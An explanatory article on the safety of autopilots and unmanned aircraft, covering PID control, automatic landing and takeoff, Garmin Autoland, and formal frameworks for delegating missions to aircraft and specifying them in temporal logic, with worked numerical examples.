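# Safety of AI autopilots and unmanned aircraft: delegated missions, mission planning and learning from pilots

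## What do autopilots and unmanned aircraft already do for themselves?

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls to hold or follow commanded values such as heading, altitude and speed. The Sperry Corporation built the first gyroscopic autopilot in 1912. It linked gyroscopic instruments to the aeroplane's control surfaces so that the aeroplane could fly straight and level on a compass course without a pilot's constant attention. An unmanned aircraft system (UAS) consists of an aircraft with no pilot on board, a ground station and the data link between them. A person called the operator gives the aircraft its mission and supervises it.

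Autopilots and unmanned aircraft still leave a good deal of work to people, and two lines of research aim to reduce it. One lets an operator hand over a whole mission, which the aircraft plans, checks and flies. The other trains an autopilot on recordings of pilots or other skilled controllers. Either would add to, or replace part of, the extensive ordinary automation that already works well.

### The layers of automatic flight

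Engineers build automatic flight control in layers, the lowest of which stabilises the aircraft. When a gust pitches the nose up, a gyroscope measures how fast the nose is rising, and a computer moves the elevator (the hinged surface on the tail that raises and lowers the nose) to counter it. The correction takes a fraction of a second, and the pilot may never notice it. *Toward Intelligent Flight Control* (Stengel, 1993) suggests that such systems were the first "intelligent" flight controls that did not rely on the human pilot. The Wright brothers had not wanted automatic stabilisation. One of them wrote, about turbulence, that it seemed preferable "to depend entirely on intelligent control", by which he meant the pilot's.

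The middle layer guides the aircraft along a path between waypoints, which are set positions on the map. For example, if the aircraft has drifted left of the line between two waypoints, guidance software calculates a heading a few degrees further right. The autopilot banks the aircraft until it reaches that heading, and the stabilising layer keeps the bank steady in rough air.

The top layer manages the mission, which includes choosing the next waypoint, checking whether the fuel will last, and deciding when to divert to another destination. On an airliner, a flight management computer does part of this work and the crew does the rest.

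The inner loops make small corrections quickly and the outer loops make large changes slowly, so an engineer designing the guidance can usually assume the aircraft is stable. Stengel divides the pilot's job along similar lines, into sensing, regulation (correcting the difference between what the aircraft is doing and what it should be doing) and decision making. Sensing and regulation leave little time for thought, and automating them gives the pilot time to deal with unlikely events. People still make most of the decisions about what to do next.

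### How a controller holds an altitude

Much of the regulation in a modern autopilot comes from the PID controller, whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative. It is a feedback controller: it measures the result of its own commands and corrects them. It starts from the error $e$, the commanded value minus the measured one, and adds up three terms:

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

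Here $u$ is the command the controller passes to the layer below, and the three $K$s are numbers, called gains, that engineers choose to suit the aircraft.

An example with invented numbers shows what each term does. The pilot has commanded 10,000 feet and the aircraft is flying level at 9,900, so the error is 100 feet. If $u$ is the change in the angle of the nose and $K_p$ is 0.02 degrees per foot, the proportional term raises the nose by 2 degrees, and the aircraft starts to climb.

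With the proportional term alone, the nose would stay up until the aircraft reached 10,000 feet. Aircraft take time to stop climbing, so this one would overshoot, come back down and overshoot again. The derivative term prevents most of that. At 9,950 feet, the proportional term contributes 1 degree of nose-up pitch. The aircraft is climbing at 10 feet per second, so the error is shrinking at the same rate. With $K_d$ at 0.05, the derivative term subtracts half a degree, and the nose starts to come down before the aircraft reaches 10,000 feet.

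The integral term corrects errors that persist. If the aircraft is heavier than usual, it might need an extra half degree of nose-up just to stay level. The proportional term supplies half a degree only when the error is 25 feet, so on its own it would let the aircraft settle at 9,975 feet. With $K_i$ at 0.001, a 25-foot error adds another 0.025 degrees every second. The total builds up until the integral term supplies the whole half degree and the error is gone.

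This method needs little computation, and an engineer can calculate how it will behave. But the controller responds only to the size and history of the error, so it treats the same error the same way whether the cause is a gust, a heavy load or ice on the wing. Gains that suit the cruise may be wrong at landing speed, so engineers often store several sets and have the autopilot switch among them.

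### Takeoff, landing and emergencies

Airliners can land automatically without machine learning, and have done so with passengers aboard since the 1960s. A transmitter at the runway sends two radio signals, one marking the centreline and one marking the correct slope of descent, and the autopilot follows them much as it would any other commanded path. At about 50 feet, a radar altimeter reading triggers the flare, the slight raising of the nose that softens the touchdown.

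Under the standards for landings in the poorest visibility, known as Category III, an aircraft must have two or three independent sets of the critical equipment, so that one failure does not leave it without guidance near the ground. The airport needs suitable equipment too. Wind also limits automatic landings, and the maximum crosswind for the Boeing 747-400 is 25 knots.

The crew also has to set up the system. *Landing a plane without training might just be possible. Here's how* (Hughes, 2026) describes a 20-step procedure that a Boeing 737 instructor wrote for a non-pilot in an emergency. Even with autoland, that person would have to set the speed, heading and altitude and operate the flaps and landing gear.

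Takeoff stayed manual for much longer. Airline pilots could engage the autopilot shortly after leaving the ground, but they raised the nose by hand to lift the aircraft off the runway, a step called rotation. In November 2026, Brazil's aviation authority certified an automatic takeoff system made by Embraer. Ryan (2026) reported in *Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification* that the E195-E2 regional jet will be the first commercial aircraft to have it.

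Certification is an aviation authority's finding that an aircraft or system meets the applicable safety requirements. It is meant to give passengers and people on the ground a better reason than the manufacturer's assurance to believe that the aircraft or system is safe enough for a stated use.

Embraer's automatic takeoff system performs the rotation and the first part of the climb, but it does not taxi the aircraft or manage a whole departure, as Air Data News' *Embraer nears certification of world's first automatic takeoff system* explained before Brazil approved it. Pilots still steer the aircraft along the runway, according to Airways Magazine's *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff*. Headlines tend to omit these limits, and Szondy's (2026) *World's first commercial airliner cleared for fully autonomous takeoff* overstates what was approved.

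The benefit is that a computer raises the nose the same way on every takeoff. A long aircraft can strike its tail on the runway if the nose comes up too far, so airlines must leave a margin for variation between pilots. A consistent computer can use some of that margin. Embraer estimated in 2024 that this would add 250 to 500 nautical miles of range on certain restricted runways at the same takeoff weight.

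Some small aircraft have a system that airliners lack, Garmin Autoland, which can take over when nobody on board is able to fly. It starts when a passenger presses a button, or by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. It then chooses an airport, plots a route around terrain and bad weather, radios air traffic control, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

Garmin obtained the first certification for its Autoland system in May 2020, more than four years after its first fully automatic test landing. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models carried the system, including the first twin-engine jets. The aviation news outlet The Air Current describes the system as deterministic, meaning it performs repeatably within the limits of its certification. Garmin's engineers developed the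 control laws for the approach and touchdown, and an explainable algorithm picks the airport based on factors such as runway dimensions, wind and rain.

Garmin Autoland has a good record in real emergencies, but that record consists of one activation as of 15 October 2026, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet above Colorado. The system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver while announcing over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated. Both pilots were in fact conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and had decided to leave the system on.

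One success is almost no evidence of how often the system would fail. Confidence in it rests on Garmin's flight tests and failure analysis, and on the narrow use that the authorities approved. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified it for emergencies in which the pilots cannot fly. The likely alternative in such an emergency is a fatal crash, so Garmin could meet a lower standard of reliability than the one for airliner autoland, where the target is no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. The system cannot break off a bad approach and try again (a go-around). That limitation is tolerable in a last resort but would be serious in equipment for everyday use.

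### How an unmanned aircraft gets its mission

Unmanned aircraft have the same layers, with the top one split between the aircraft and the ground. *High-level Mission Specification and Planning for Collaborative Unmanned Aircraft Systems using Delegation* (Doherty, Heintz and Kvarnström, 2013) describes two aircraft flown by the researchers' laboratory at Linköping University in Sweden. The larger, a modified Yamaha RMAX helicopter 3.6 metres long, carried three computers. One flew the helicopter using GPS, a barometric altimeter and other sensors, another processed images from a colour camera and a thermal one, and the third did the planning. The smaller, a four-rotor aircraft called the LinkQuad, weighed at most 1.4 kilograms and could fly for up to 40 minutes. Operators worked with both aircraft through ground stations.

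Unmanned aircraft with autopilots can take off, hover, fly to a waypoint and land without anyone touching the controls. The conventional way to plan a mission is to write a list of waypoints and attach a sensor task to each, such as taking a photograph.

Suppose an emergency team wants to photograph a flooded village measuring 600 metres by 400 (the numbers are again illustrative). From the chosen height the camera covers a strip 50 metres wide, so the aircraft must fly eight parallel passes. The operator enters sixteen waypoints, one for each end of each pass, with an altitude, a speed and an instruction to start or stop the camera. At 5 metres per second the pattern takes about 17 minutes. If the team then wants sharper pictures and halves the height, the strip is half as wide, and the mission grows to sixteen passes, thirty-two waypoints and 33 minutes. A LinkQuad can fly for 40 minutes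 at most, so the battery may not last once the flight out and back, or a headwind, is included.

A drawing tool could save the typing by generating the points from a rectangle on a map. The harder problem is that the list contains only points and camera commands. It doesn't record that the flight was meant to cover the whole village or that the team needs the pictures before dark, so no program can check the list against those aims, and an altitude with a missing digit is still a valid entry.

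Doherty and colleagues called this way of working slow and error-prone because operators have to write missions in low-level detail and have no automatic way to generate or verify them. Planning software has improved since 2013, but a bare list of waypoints still has these weaknesses. Doherty and colleagues add that the person writing the mission may not know exactly what each aircraft can do, and so cannot tell whether a deadline is realistic. With several aircraft, the operator must also decide which one does what, and some may already have other jobs.

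### Two ways to extend the automation

Doherty and colleagues propose to fix this with delegation, which means handing a task to an agent that accepts responsibility for carrying it out within stated constraints. The operator would ask for pictures of the village by a certain time. The aircraft would plan the passes, check them against its battery and the deadline, and reject the task if it could not do it. The lower layers don't have to change, so a PID controller can still hold the altitude.

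The second extension does change the lower layers. In *Autonomous flight cycles and extreme landings of airliners beyond the current limits*, Baomar and Bentley (2021) argue that conventional autopilots cannot fly a complete trip, because pilots must keep engaging them and updating their settings. They also argue that these autopilots cannot cope with severe weather, especially when landing. They think engineers cannot foresee every combination of crosswind, gust and turbulence and write a rule for each.

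The first complaint is now somewhat out of date. Embraer has automated part of the takeoff, and Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot for the Cessna Caravan, a small utility aeroplane, that would stay engaged from taxi to landing. The complaint about weather is stronger, because automatic landing has wind limits and pilots do land by hand in conditions that rule it out.

Baomar and Bentley's alternative is to have the autopilot learn from someone who can already do the job. The autopilot learns a policy, which is the rule that turns what the aircraft senses into commands. The policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that a training program sets from examples. The examples come from an expert, which is the pilot, conventional controller or planner that the policy should copy. This kind of training is called imitation learning.

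A PID controller also turns measurements into commands, but it has only three gains, and anyone who reads them can work out what it will command when the aircraft is 100 feet low. A large network may have millions of numbers, and engineers cannot understand its behavior as well by reading them. Baomar and Bentley accept that this is a problem for safety-critical use, so they use many small networks, each with its own task, that engineers can test separately.

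## What does it mean to delegate a mission to an aircraft?

In delegation, the agent that hands over a task is the delegator, and the agent that accepts responsibility for it is the contractor. Doherty and colleagues count both an aircraft with its software and a person working through a ground station as agents, and either can be the delegator or the contractor.

Delegating a mission differs from giving a command. If a pilot commands 10,000 feet, a simple autopilot starts to climb without checking whether the aircraft has enough fuel to get there, and it can't refuse. A contractor must check, as well as it can, that it can do the task within the delegator's constraints, and refuse if it can't. If it accepts, it must do everything in its power to complete the task, and it often has some choice about how.

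An aircraft cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so its "responsibility" here is limited to doing the task or reporting to the delegator that it can't. Miller's *Delegation Architectures*, which deals with unmanned military vehicles, requires the human supervisor to keep overall responsibility for the outcome, and enough authority to match. Doherty and colleagues assign overall responsibility for a mission to a single agent, which may be an aircraft. The two positions are compatible if the aircraft is responsible to the operator for the task and the operator is responsible to everyone else for having delegated it.

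### Delegation and levels of automation

Engineers often describe the division of work between people and machines as a "level of automation". The idea goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Sheridan's scale has ten levels. At level 7, the machine acts on its own and then has to report what it did. At level 10, it acts without consulting anyone.

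A single number is too coarse to describe the level of automation in most systems. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it, each of which can have its own level. For instance, an aircraft might take thermal pictures without help but leave a person to decide whether a warm spot is a lost walker or a sheep.

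In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) argued that these scales mainly describe authority, meaning how far the machine can go without approval. A delegator also has to choose a task and the resources for it. The task can be large ("fly over the target and photograph it") or small ("fly to this waypoint"), and the resources might be one aircraft or a squad.

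Miller lists seven grades of authority. With full authority, the contractor (here, the aircraft) acts and need not report. In descending order, the other grades let it act and report, act unless the supervisor overrides it, act only after approval, recommend a plan, comment on the supervisor's own plan, or do none of these. A single mission can use several grades. For example, an aircraft might need approval to take off, have full authority over its route, and only recommend how to photograph the target. It might also have free use of one camera but need permission to use another.

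A level of automation is therefore only part of a delegation. An operator who sets an aircraft to level 7 must still give it a mission.

### A request that the aircraft can refuse

The formal account of delegation grew out of work by Castelfranchi and Falcone, two researchers at Italy's National Research Council who wanted a general theory of cooperation between agents. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, they define a task as an action paired with the goal it should achieve. They distinguish delegation by agreement from a weaker kind, in which one agent counts on what another will do anyway. For example, an operator may know that a mapping company will photograph a valley at noon and plan to use the pictures. If the company cancels the flight, it has broken no promise to the operator.

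Doherty and colleagues formalise only delegation by agreement, which they call strong delegation. They add constraints to the task, so that it has three parts:

$$\tau = \langle \alpha, \varphi, \text{constraints} \rangle$$

Here $\tau$ is the task, $\alpha$ is a plan and $\varphi$ is the goal. In a search for a missing walker in a valley one kilometre long and 400 metres wide, the plan could be a list of passes along the valley. The goal is to photograph the whole valley with the thermal camera. The constraints might be to finish within 50 minutes and stay between 30 and 50 metres above the ground.

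The delegator hands over the task with a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. Doherty and colleagues write this speech act as S-Delegate($A$, $B$, $\tau$), where $A$ is the delegator, $B$ is the contractor and $\tau$ is the task. It is a request that $B$ may refuse.

The conditions on this speech act use words such as "believe" and "intend", which for an aircraft refer to states of its software. Roughly, the aircraft "believes" it can do a task if its planning programs have searched for a way to do it and found one.

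Four conditions must hold for the request to succeed. The operator must have the goal of getting the valley photographed. The operator must believe that the aircraft can do the task, and must also believe that they depend on the aircraft for it. The aircraft must believe that it can do the task. In symbols, where the subscript shows whose goal, belief or ability it is:

$$\text{Goal}_A(\varphi) \qquad \text{Bel}_A\text{Can}_B(\tau)$$
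$$\text{Bel}_A(\text{Dependent}(A,B,\tau)) \qquad \text{Bel}_B\text{Can}_B(\tau)$$

Falcone and Castelfranchi allow the dependence to be mild. The delegator may be able to do the task but have broader goals, such as saving time, that depend on somebody else doing it. *A Delegation-Based Architecture for Collaborative Robotics* (Doherty, Heintz and Landén, 2011) describes a stricter procedure, in which an aircraft first checks whether it can achieve the goal alone and looks for a contractor only if it can't.

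Six things hold if the delegation succeeds:

1. The aircraft has the goal of photographing the valley, and believes that it has this goal.
2. It has a commitment to perform the task.
3. It believes that the operator has the same goal.
4. It can do the task. It therefore also believes that it can, and intends to do it.
5. The operator intends the aircraft to carry out the plan within the constraints.
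6. The operator and the aircraft mutually believe all of this, and also that the aircraft has a commitment to the operator to do the task.

The same six in symbols are:

$$\text{Goal}_B(\varphi) \wedge \text{Bel}_B\text{Goal}_B(\varphi) \qquad \text{Committed}_B(\tau) \qquad \text{Bel}_B\text{Goal}_A(\varphi)$$
$$\text{Can}_B(\tau) \qquad \text{Intend}_A(\text{do}_B(\langle \alpha, \text{constraints} \rangle))$$
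$$\text{MutualBel}_{AB}(\text{all of the above} \wedge \text{SociallyCommitted}(B,A,\tau))$$

Mutual belief means that each side believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. If the aircraft accepts the search but its reply never reaches the operator, they lack mutual belief, and the operator might send another aircraft into the same valley at the same height.

The software carries out the speech act as an exchange of messages. The delegator sends the task and its constraints to a possible contractor and asks for a proposal. The contractor either refuses or replies with a concrete proposal, which the delegator can accept or turn down. The Linköping group kept the idea in later work with ETH Zurich on mapping with several aircraft, which Doherty, Kvarnström and colleagues describe in *A Collaborative Framework for 3D Mapping using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*.

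### One search, delegated as a route and as a goal

In closed delegation, the delegator specifies the task completely, and the contractor must keep to both the plan and the goal. In open delegation, the delegator leaves some or all of the plan to the contractor.

The search shows the difference (the numbers are again illustrative). The valley runs west to east, and the camera covers a strip 40 metres wide. The operator writes a route of ten one-kilometre passes along the valley. The aircraft flies at 5 metres per second through the air, and its battery lasts an hour. In still air, the passes take 33 minutes.

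Now a wind of 3 metres per second blows from the west. The aircraft's ground speed is 8 metres per second going east but only 2 going west. Flying the ten passes on this route would take 52 minutes, which is over the 50-minute limit, so under closed delegation the aircraft has to refuse.

Under open delegation, the operator gives only the goal and the constraints, so the aircraft can plan 25 short passes across the valley. They add up to the same ten kilometres, but the wind always comes from the side, so the aircraft makes 4 metres per second over the ground in both directions. The passes take 42 minutes, which leaves some time for the turns, so the aircraft can accept the mission.

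In the formal account, the contractor's plan $\alpha'$ replaces the delegator's plan $\alpha$, possibly with revised constraints. The delegator must still agree that the new plan is viable, and how closely they examine it depends on how much autonomy they allow the contractor.

Falcone and Castelfranchi think open delegation is often unavoidable, because the delegator doesn't know enough about local conditions to specify everything. The operator of the search may not know how hard the wind is blowing in the valley. They also point out that delegation to an autonomous agent is never completely closed, since the agent has to monitor and adapt its own actions, as an aircraft on a fixed route does when it corrects for gusts.

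Many tasks fall between a fixed route and a bare goal. Doherty and colleagues give the example of a scan at any height from 30 to 50 metres, after which the aircraft may land at either of two bases or in an alternative area. Adjustable autonomy means changing how much the aircraft decides for itself as the situation changes. The operator can reduce this autonomy by adding constraints or specifying more of the plan, and increase it by removing them. The aircraft can vary how much of its freedom it uses during the flight, but can't exceed the operator's limits without a specific agreement. If the wind picked up halfway through the fixed route, the aircraft would need the operator's consent before switching to short passes. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001) discuss when to modify a delegation that an agent has already given or received in *The human in the loop of a delegated agent*.

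In mixed-initiative interaction, either side can start the negotiation. The aircraft might find a warm spot that its software can't classify and delegate the job of identifying it to the operator. Formally, this is the same speech act with the roles reversed, so the operator may refuse. A busy operator may also miss the message, so the aircraft needs a safe action that doesn't depend on an answer.

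Engineers disagree about what delegation is. Doherty and colleagues treat all agents as conceptually equal and let the control structure change from mission to mission. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, holds that delegation is inherently hierarchical, with a supervisor handing part of their authority to a subordinate. Miller's version makes it clearer who can overrule whom, whereas Doherty and colleagues' version requires someone to write that into the constraints.

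### Playbook and five ways to delegate

Miller developed his approach partly with Parasuraman, and it comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It began with a staffing problem. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) reported in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* that each unmanned aircraft then flying in Afghanistan was said to need four or five people to control it. The US military research agency DARPA wanted one person to control five or more aircraft.

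The Playbook software is modeled on the way a quarterback in American football runs a team by calling plays. A play is a named template with a goal and a range of acceptable ways to reach it. All the players know the template, so the quarterback can start a complicated action with a few words. Playbook stores its plays in a task model that the operator and the planning program share. Each task in the model breaks down into smaller ones, with rules about which are optional and which must come first.

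In one prototype for unmanned combat aircraft, the operator could choose a mission called "airfield denial". The task model already included the mission's three parts: a way in, an attack and a way out. The operator had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and could then press "Finish Plan" to have the planner fill in the rest. An operator who wanted more control could also choose the aircraft, the formation and individual waypoints. If the target was too far for the fuel on board, the planner reported that it couldn't make a plan. A complete plan for several aircraft could take as few as five selections.

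Miller distinguishes five methods of delegation, which an operator can combine. Each gives the contractor a different duty. The examples here apply the methods to the search.

| Method | Example | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Photograph the whole valley | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| Plan | Fly these ten passes | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
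| Prohibition | Don't fly over the road | Avoid this if possible, or report that it can't |
| Stipulation | Include the footbridge | Do this if possible, or report that it can't |
| Priorities | Early pictures of the stream are worth more than late pictures of the ridge | Get the most value under these priorities |

Miller's duty for a plan is weaker than the one in S-Delegate. If mist hides the ground, an aircraft that flies all ten passes has done what Miller asks, even though the pictures are useless. Under S-Delegate, it also has the goal of photographing the valley, so it has not finished the task. Attaching a goal even to a fixed route is safer, because the software can then check the result against that goal.

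Priorities are the only method that doesn't require a report of failure. Miller's example is a system that shares out radio bandwidth on a battlefield. A commander might give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, but raise it to 0.8 when the request comes from a reconnaissance task. A controller then serves the most valuable requests first. Priorities are useful when nobody can foresee the details, but they suit preferences better than safety limits, because a valuable enough photograph can outweigh the points assigned to staying away from a road.

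When Miller described the five methods, the Playbook prototypes supported only plans and stipulations, and a separate system handled priorities. The scheme was well reasoned, but neither system had gone through rigorous trials with operators, so there was no evidence that it improved their performance.

### When the contractor is wrong about what it can do

The conditions for S-Delegate have a gap. Before the delegation, the aircraft only has to believe that it can do the task, but afterwards it must actually be able to do it. Nothing in the definition ensures that the belief is correct.

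In the valley, the aircraft accepted the search because its planner assumed a wind of 3 metres per second. If the wind is actually 4.5 metres per second, the aircraft's ground speed on the short passes drops from 4 metres per second to about 2.2. The search would then take 76 minutes, but the battery lasts only 60. By the formal definition, this delegation never succeeded because one of its postconditions was false, although the operator and the aircraft would both have recorded it as a success.

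For Doherty, Heintz and Landén, the fundamental problem is determining efficiently whether an agent can do a task. They tie "can" to calculations about time, space and resources, which are only as accurate as the figures used in them. Safety therefore depends on how accurately the aircraft models itself and its surroundings, and on how soon it detects an error.

The ten conditions also don't settle what should happen after that, because they contain no rule for a contractor that finds out halfway that it can't finish. Miller wants the planner to keep monitoring the flight and to report when a headwind or a fault makes the plan unlikely to work. Reporting doesn't help if the data link is down, so the aircraft also needs to keep enough battery for a safe landing.

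### When the goal leaves something out

An operator in a hurry might ask for pictures of as much of the valley as possible and forget to say that the aircraft should come back. One plan that meets the request is to use the whole battery taking pictures and crash at the far end. All ten conditions can still hold. The operator does want the pictures and the aircraft can take them, but the conditions don't require the task to include everything the operator cares about.

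Miller uses the term "backplane" for the shared rules and priorities that an instruction leaves unstated. A football captain doesn't have to tell the players not to shoot the other team, and the rule book generally doesn't either. An aircraft has only the backplane that engineers have built into it. Many unmanned aircraft already have rules to return to a set point if they lose the control signal, and to give an alert when they have only enough fuel left to get home. Miller suggests applying such rules before the flight as well, so that the software would warn the operator about a plan that uses up the fuel needed to get home.

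It is less clear how much a contractor should do about a bad instruction. Miller describes delegation as a contract in which the supervisor won't blame a subordinate who stays within the delegated limits. Under this contract, spotting a mistake in the instruction is helpful but isn't the subordinate's responsibility. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect more from a good contractor. It might do more than the delegator asked, get the same result by a different method, or even set the request aside to protect an interest that the delegator overlooked.

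They also recognise a drawback, which is that a more capable and independent agent is more likely to do something the delegator didn't expect. When several agents share a plan, one well-meant change can be fatal. An aircraft that finishes early and continues into the next valley to look for the walker could collide with a rescue helicopter. It seems better for an aircraft to flag the problem and ask before changing the plan, at least when there is time to wait for an answer. But software can only flag a conflict with a rule that someone has written down. The safety question is therefore which assumptions every mission should include as constraints, and who should identify them.

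### When the contractor passes the task on

Delegation can be recursive. The aircraft searching the valley might keep the western half and delegate the eastern half to another aircraft. The first aircraft remains responsible to the operator for the whole search, and the second is responsible to the first for the eastern half. Doherty and colleagues describe the result as a network of responsibilities, which can extend down to single actions. The agents can also belong to different organisations. Norman and Reed (2009) mention goals that pass between software agents representing different companies.

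Falcone and Castelfranchi note that when a plan is built up in this way, there may be nobody who knows all of it. Each part is known to at least one agent, but the operator may not know how the contractor has divided the work, and the other aircraft may know only its own half. That makes it harder to notice when two parts conflict.

The chance of an error about ability can also grow with the number of aircraft. The operator's belief that the search is possible now depends on two aircraft's assessments of their own abilities. If each assessment is correct 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both are correct about 90% of the time. With five aircraft, all five are correct about 77% of the time.

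Constraints can also get lost when one aircraft delegates part of its task to another. If the operator has ruled out flying over the road, the aircraft that divides the search must copy that rule into the new task. The conditions for S-Delegate don't require this, because they apply to one delegator and one contractor at a time. They also create no commitment between the operator and the second aircraft, so the system needs a separate rule to let the operator stop that aircraft directly.

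Safety here depends on whether the operator's limits and power to intervene reach every aircraft involved. Falcone and Castelfranchi also consider who checks the result. It could be the delegator, the contractor, a third agent or nobody, and the delegation may leave this implicit. If the second aircraft reports that it has covered the eastern half and nobody looks at the pictures, the rescue team could move on while the walker is still there. An operator can avoid most of these problems by forbidding the contractor to pass the task on, but the search will be slower.

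## How is a mission written so that an aircraft can check it and fly it?

An aircraft can give an operator a useful answer about whether it can fly a mission only if its software can work out what the mission involves. A list of waypoints leaves out the purpose of the flight, and a request to "keep an eye on the reactor" is too vague to test. The operator needs a mission specification, which states what a flight must achieve, in what order, and within what limits.

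Doherty and colleagues wanted a specification language that operators could read and that gave every mission one exact meaning, so that operators and programmers would interpret it the same way. It also had to allow open delegation, in which an operator could, for example, ask for any aircraft with a camera and let the software choose one.

In the Linköping system, a logic defines what each action means. The operator or a planning program combines actions into a mission, and software turns the mission into a tree of tasks. The aircraft then divide the tasks among themselves, checking as they go that the whole mission is still possible. They also monitor for problems during the flight.

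### Defining a single action

The system uses Temporal Action Logic (TAL). A temporal logic is a formal language for stating what must hold at, before, after or throughout given times. TAL describes the world as a set of features, such as the amount of fuel in an aircraft or whether it is hovering. Each feature has a value at every moment, and actions change these values.

The definition of the action "fly-to" has three parts. Slightly simplified, for an aircraft $u$ that leaves at time $t$ and reaches the position $(x', y')$ at time $t'$, they are:

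$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Precondition:}\quad & \text{fuel}_t(u) \ge F \\
\text{Effects:}\quad & \text{hovering}_{t+1}(u) = \text{false} \\
& \text{position}_{t'}(u) = (x', y') \\
& \text{fuel}_{t'}(u) = \text{fuel}_t(u) - F \\
\text{Duration:}\quad & T_{\min} \le t' - t \le T_{\max}
\end{aligned}$$

$F$ is the fuel the flight uses, and $T_{\min}$ and $T_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest times it can take. All three depend on where the aircraft starts and where it is going.

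Suppose a flight takes between 50 and 70 seconds and uses 3 litres of fuel. If an aircraft leaves with 10 litres, the definition implies that it will arrive between 50 and 70 seconds later with 7 litres left. If it has only 2 litres, the precondition fails, and the definition doesn't imply that it will arrive.

The software also has to represent what stays the same. When one aircraft flies off, a second aircraft on the ground should still be where it was. In TAL, a feature keeps its value unless an action or a stated side effect changes it, so nobody has to write a rule for everything that each action leaves unchanged. This keeps specifications short, but the assumption can be wrong. For example, the logic treats a box hanging under a helicopter as attached until some action releases it, even though a real box can fall off.

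The logic mainly defines what a mission means. Programmers or translation programs derive simpler constraints from it, and the software on board solves those in flight instead of proving theorems.

### Combining actions into a mission

A composite action builds something larger out of simpler actions. It always has the same form:

$$[t, t']\ \textbf{with}\ \bar{x}\ \textbf{do}\ \text{TASK}\ \textbf{where}\ \varphi$$

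The "with" part lists the things the software may choose, written as $\bar{x}$. The "do" part gives the task, and the "where" part gives the constraints $\varphi$ that the choices must satisfy. The whole task must happen between $t$ and $t'$. To get a video of a bridge, an operator could let the software choose the aircraft and the times, make the task "fly to the bridge, then collect video", and add the constraint that the aircraft has a camera.

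The task can be a sequence of actions or several actions at the same time. It can also contain conditions ("if the aircraft is on the ground, take off"), loops, and instructions for every aircraft of a certain kind to do something simultaneously.

A sequence requires only that the second action starts after the first has ended, so the aircraft may wait in between. An engineer who doesn't want a gap has to add a constraint that the second action starts exactly when the first ends. Doherty and colleagues chose the looser default because every unnecessary timing constraint makes a mission more likely to fail. If an aircraft arrives ten seconds late, a gap in the sequence can absorb the delay.

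### Four aircraft around a reactor

After the 2011 tsunami, it was hard to assess the damage to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant because sending people in was dangerous. Doherty and colleagues use the plant as the setting for an example mission for unmanned aircraft. Four aircraft watch a damaged reactor from four sides at the same time, while every aircraft that can look for injured people searches the surrounding area.

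The specification starts with a composite action in which one aircraft hovers at one position while it measures radiation and films the reactor. The constraints require the aircraft to have surveillance equipment and radiation protection, and the hovering, measuring and filming to start and stop together.

A second composite action uses the first one four times. It divides the area into a grid, with the reactor in cell (20, 25), and assigns each aircraft a position three cells away on a different side, at (23, 25), (17, 25), (20, 28) and (20, 22). Each aircraft flies to its position and then monitors the reactor. All four must start monitoring at the same time $s$ and stop at the same time $e$, and $e - s$ must be at least some minimum duration. The whole mission must finish by time 300.

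The paper leaves the flight times open, so the following ones are illustrative. The four flights take 40, 55, 60 and 90 seconds, and the joint monitoring must last 180 seconds. If everyone can leave at time 0, the constraints on the start of monitoring are:

$$s \ge 40, \quad s \ge 55, \quad s \ge 60, \quad s \ge 90, \quad s + 180 \le 300$$

Any start from 90 to 120 seconds satisfies all of them, so the mission is feasible. The aircraft finish at 90 + 180 = 270 seconds at the earliest. The aircraft with the shortest flight can leave 50 seconds late and still be in position at 90 seconds.

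If the longest flight takes 130 seconds, the monitoring can't end before 130 + 180 = 310 seconds. No value of $s$ is both at least 130 and at most 120, so the aircraft must refuse. The software can then look for a closer aircraft, or the operator can renegotiate. Shortening the monitoring to 170 seconds or moving the deadline to 310 would make the mission possible. Whether either change is acceptable depends on why the operator chose those limits, which the specification doesn't include.

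Some conflicts appear only when the software considers several aircraft together. With the original flight times, the aircraft with the 40-second flight might have another job and have to stop monitoring by 260 seconds. It would then have to start by 80 seconds, but the aircraft with the 90-second flight can't start before 90. Each could do its part alone, but no start time suits both.

The search for injured people runs at the same time as the monitoring and must finish by time 1000. Each aircraft has a list of grid cells and keeps scanning until it has scanned them all. An aircraft could do both jobs by monitoring the reactor first and then scanning its cells.

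### Turning the specification into something executable

The Linköping software converts the mission from a logical formula into a Task Specification Tree, which the aircraft can execute. Each node in the tree is an action, a goal, or a control structure such as "do these in order" or "do these at the same time". In the reactor mission, the node for the joint monitoring has four branches. Each branch is a sequence with two nodes below it, one for the flight and one for the monitoring.

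Every node's parameters include the agent that will do the task, the start time and the end time. A node for a flight also has a destination and perhaps a speed. The nodes also hold the constraints from the "where" part of the composite action. Different aircraft can store different nodes of one tree.

The tree specifies what to do, and programs called executors do it. Each type of aircraft has its own executor for each type of node it supports. A large helicopter and a small quadrotor can run different code for "fly-to", as long as both meet the node's requirements. Control structures also need executors. For example, the executor for a sequence starts the second task when the first has finished and the other timing constraints allow it.

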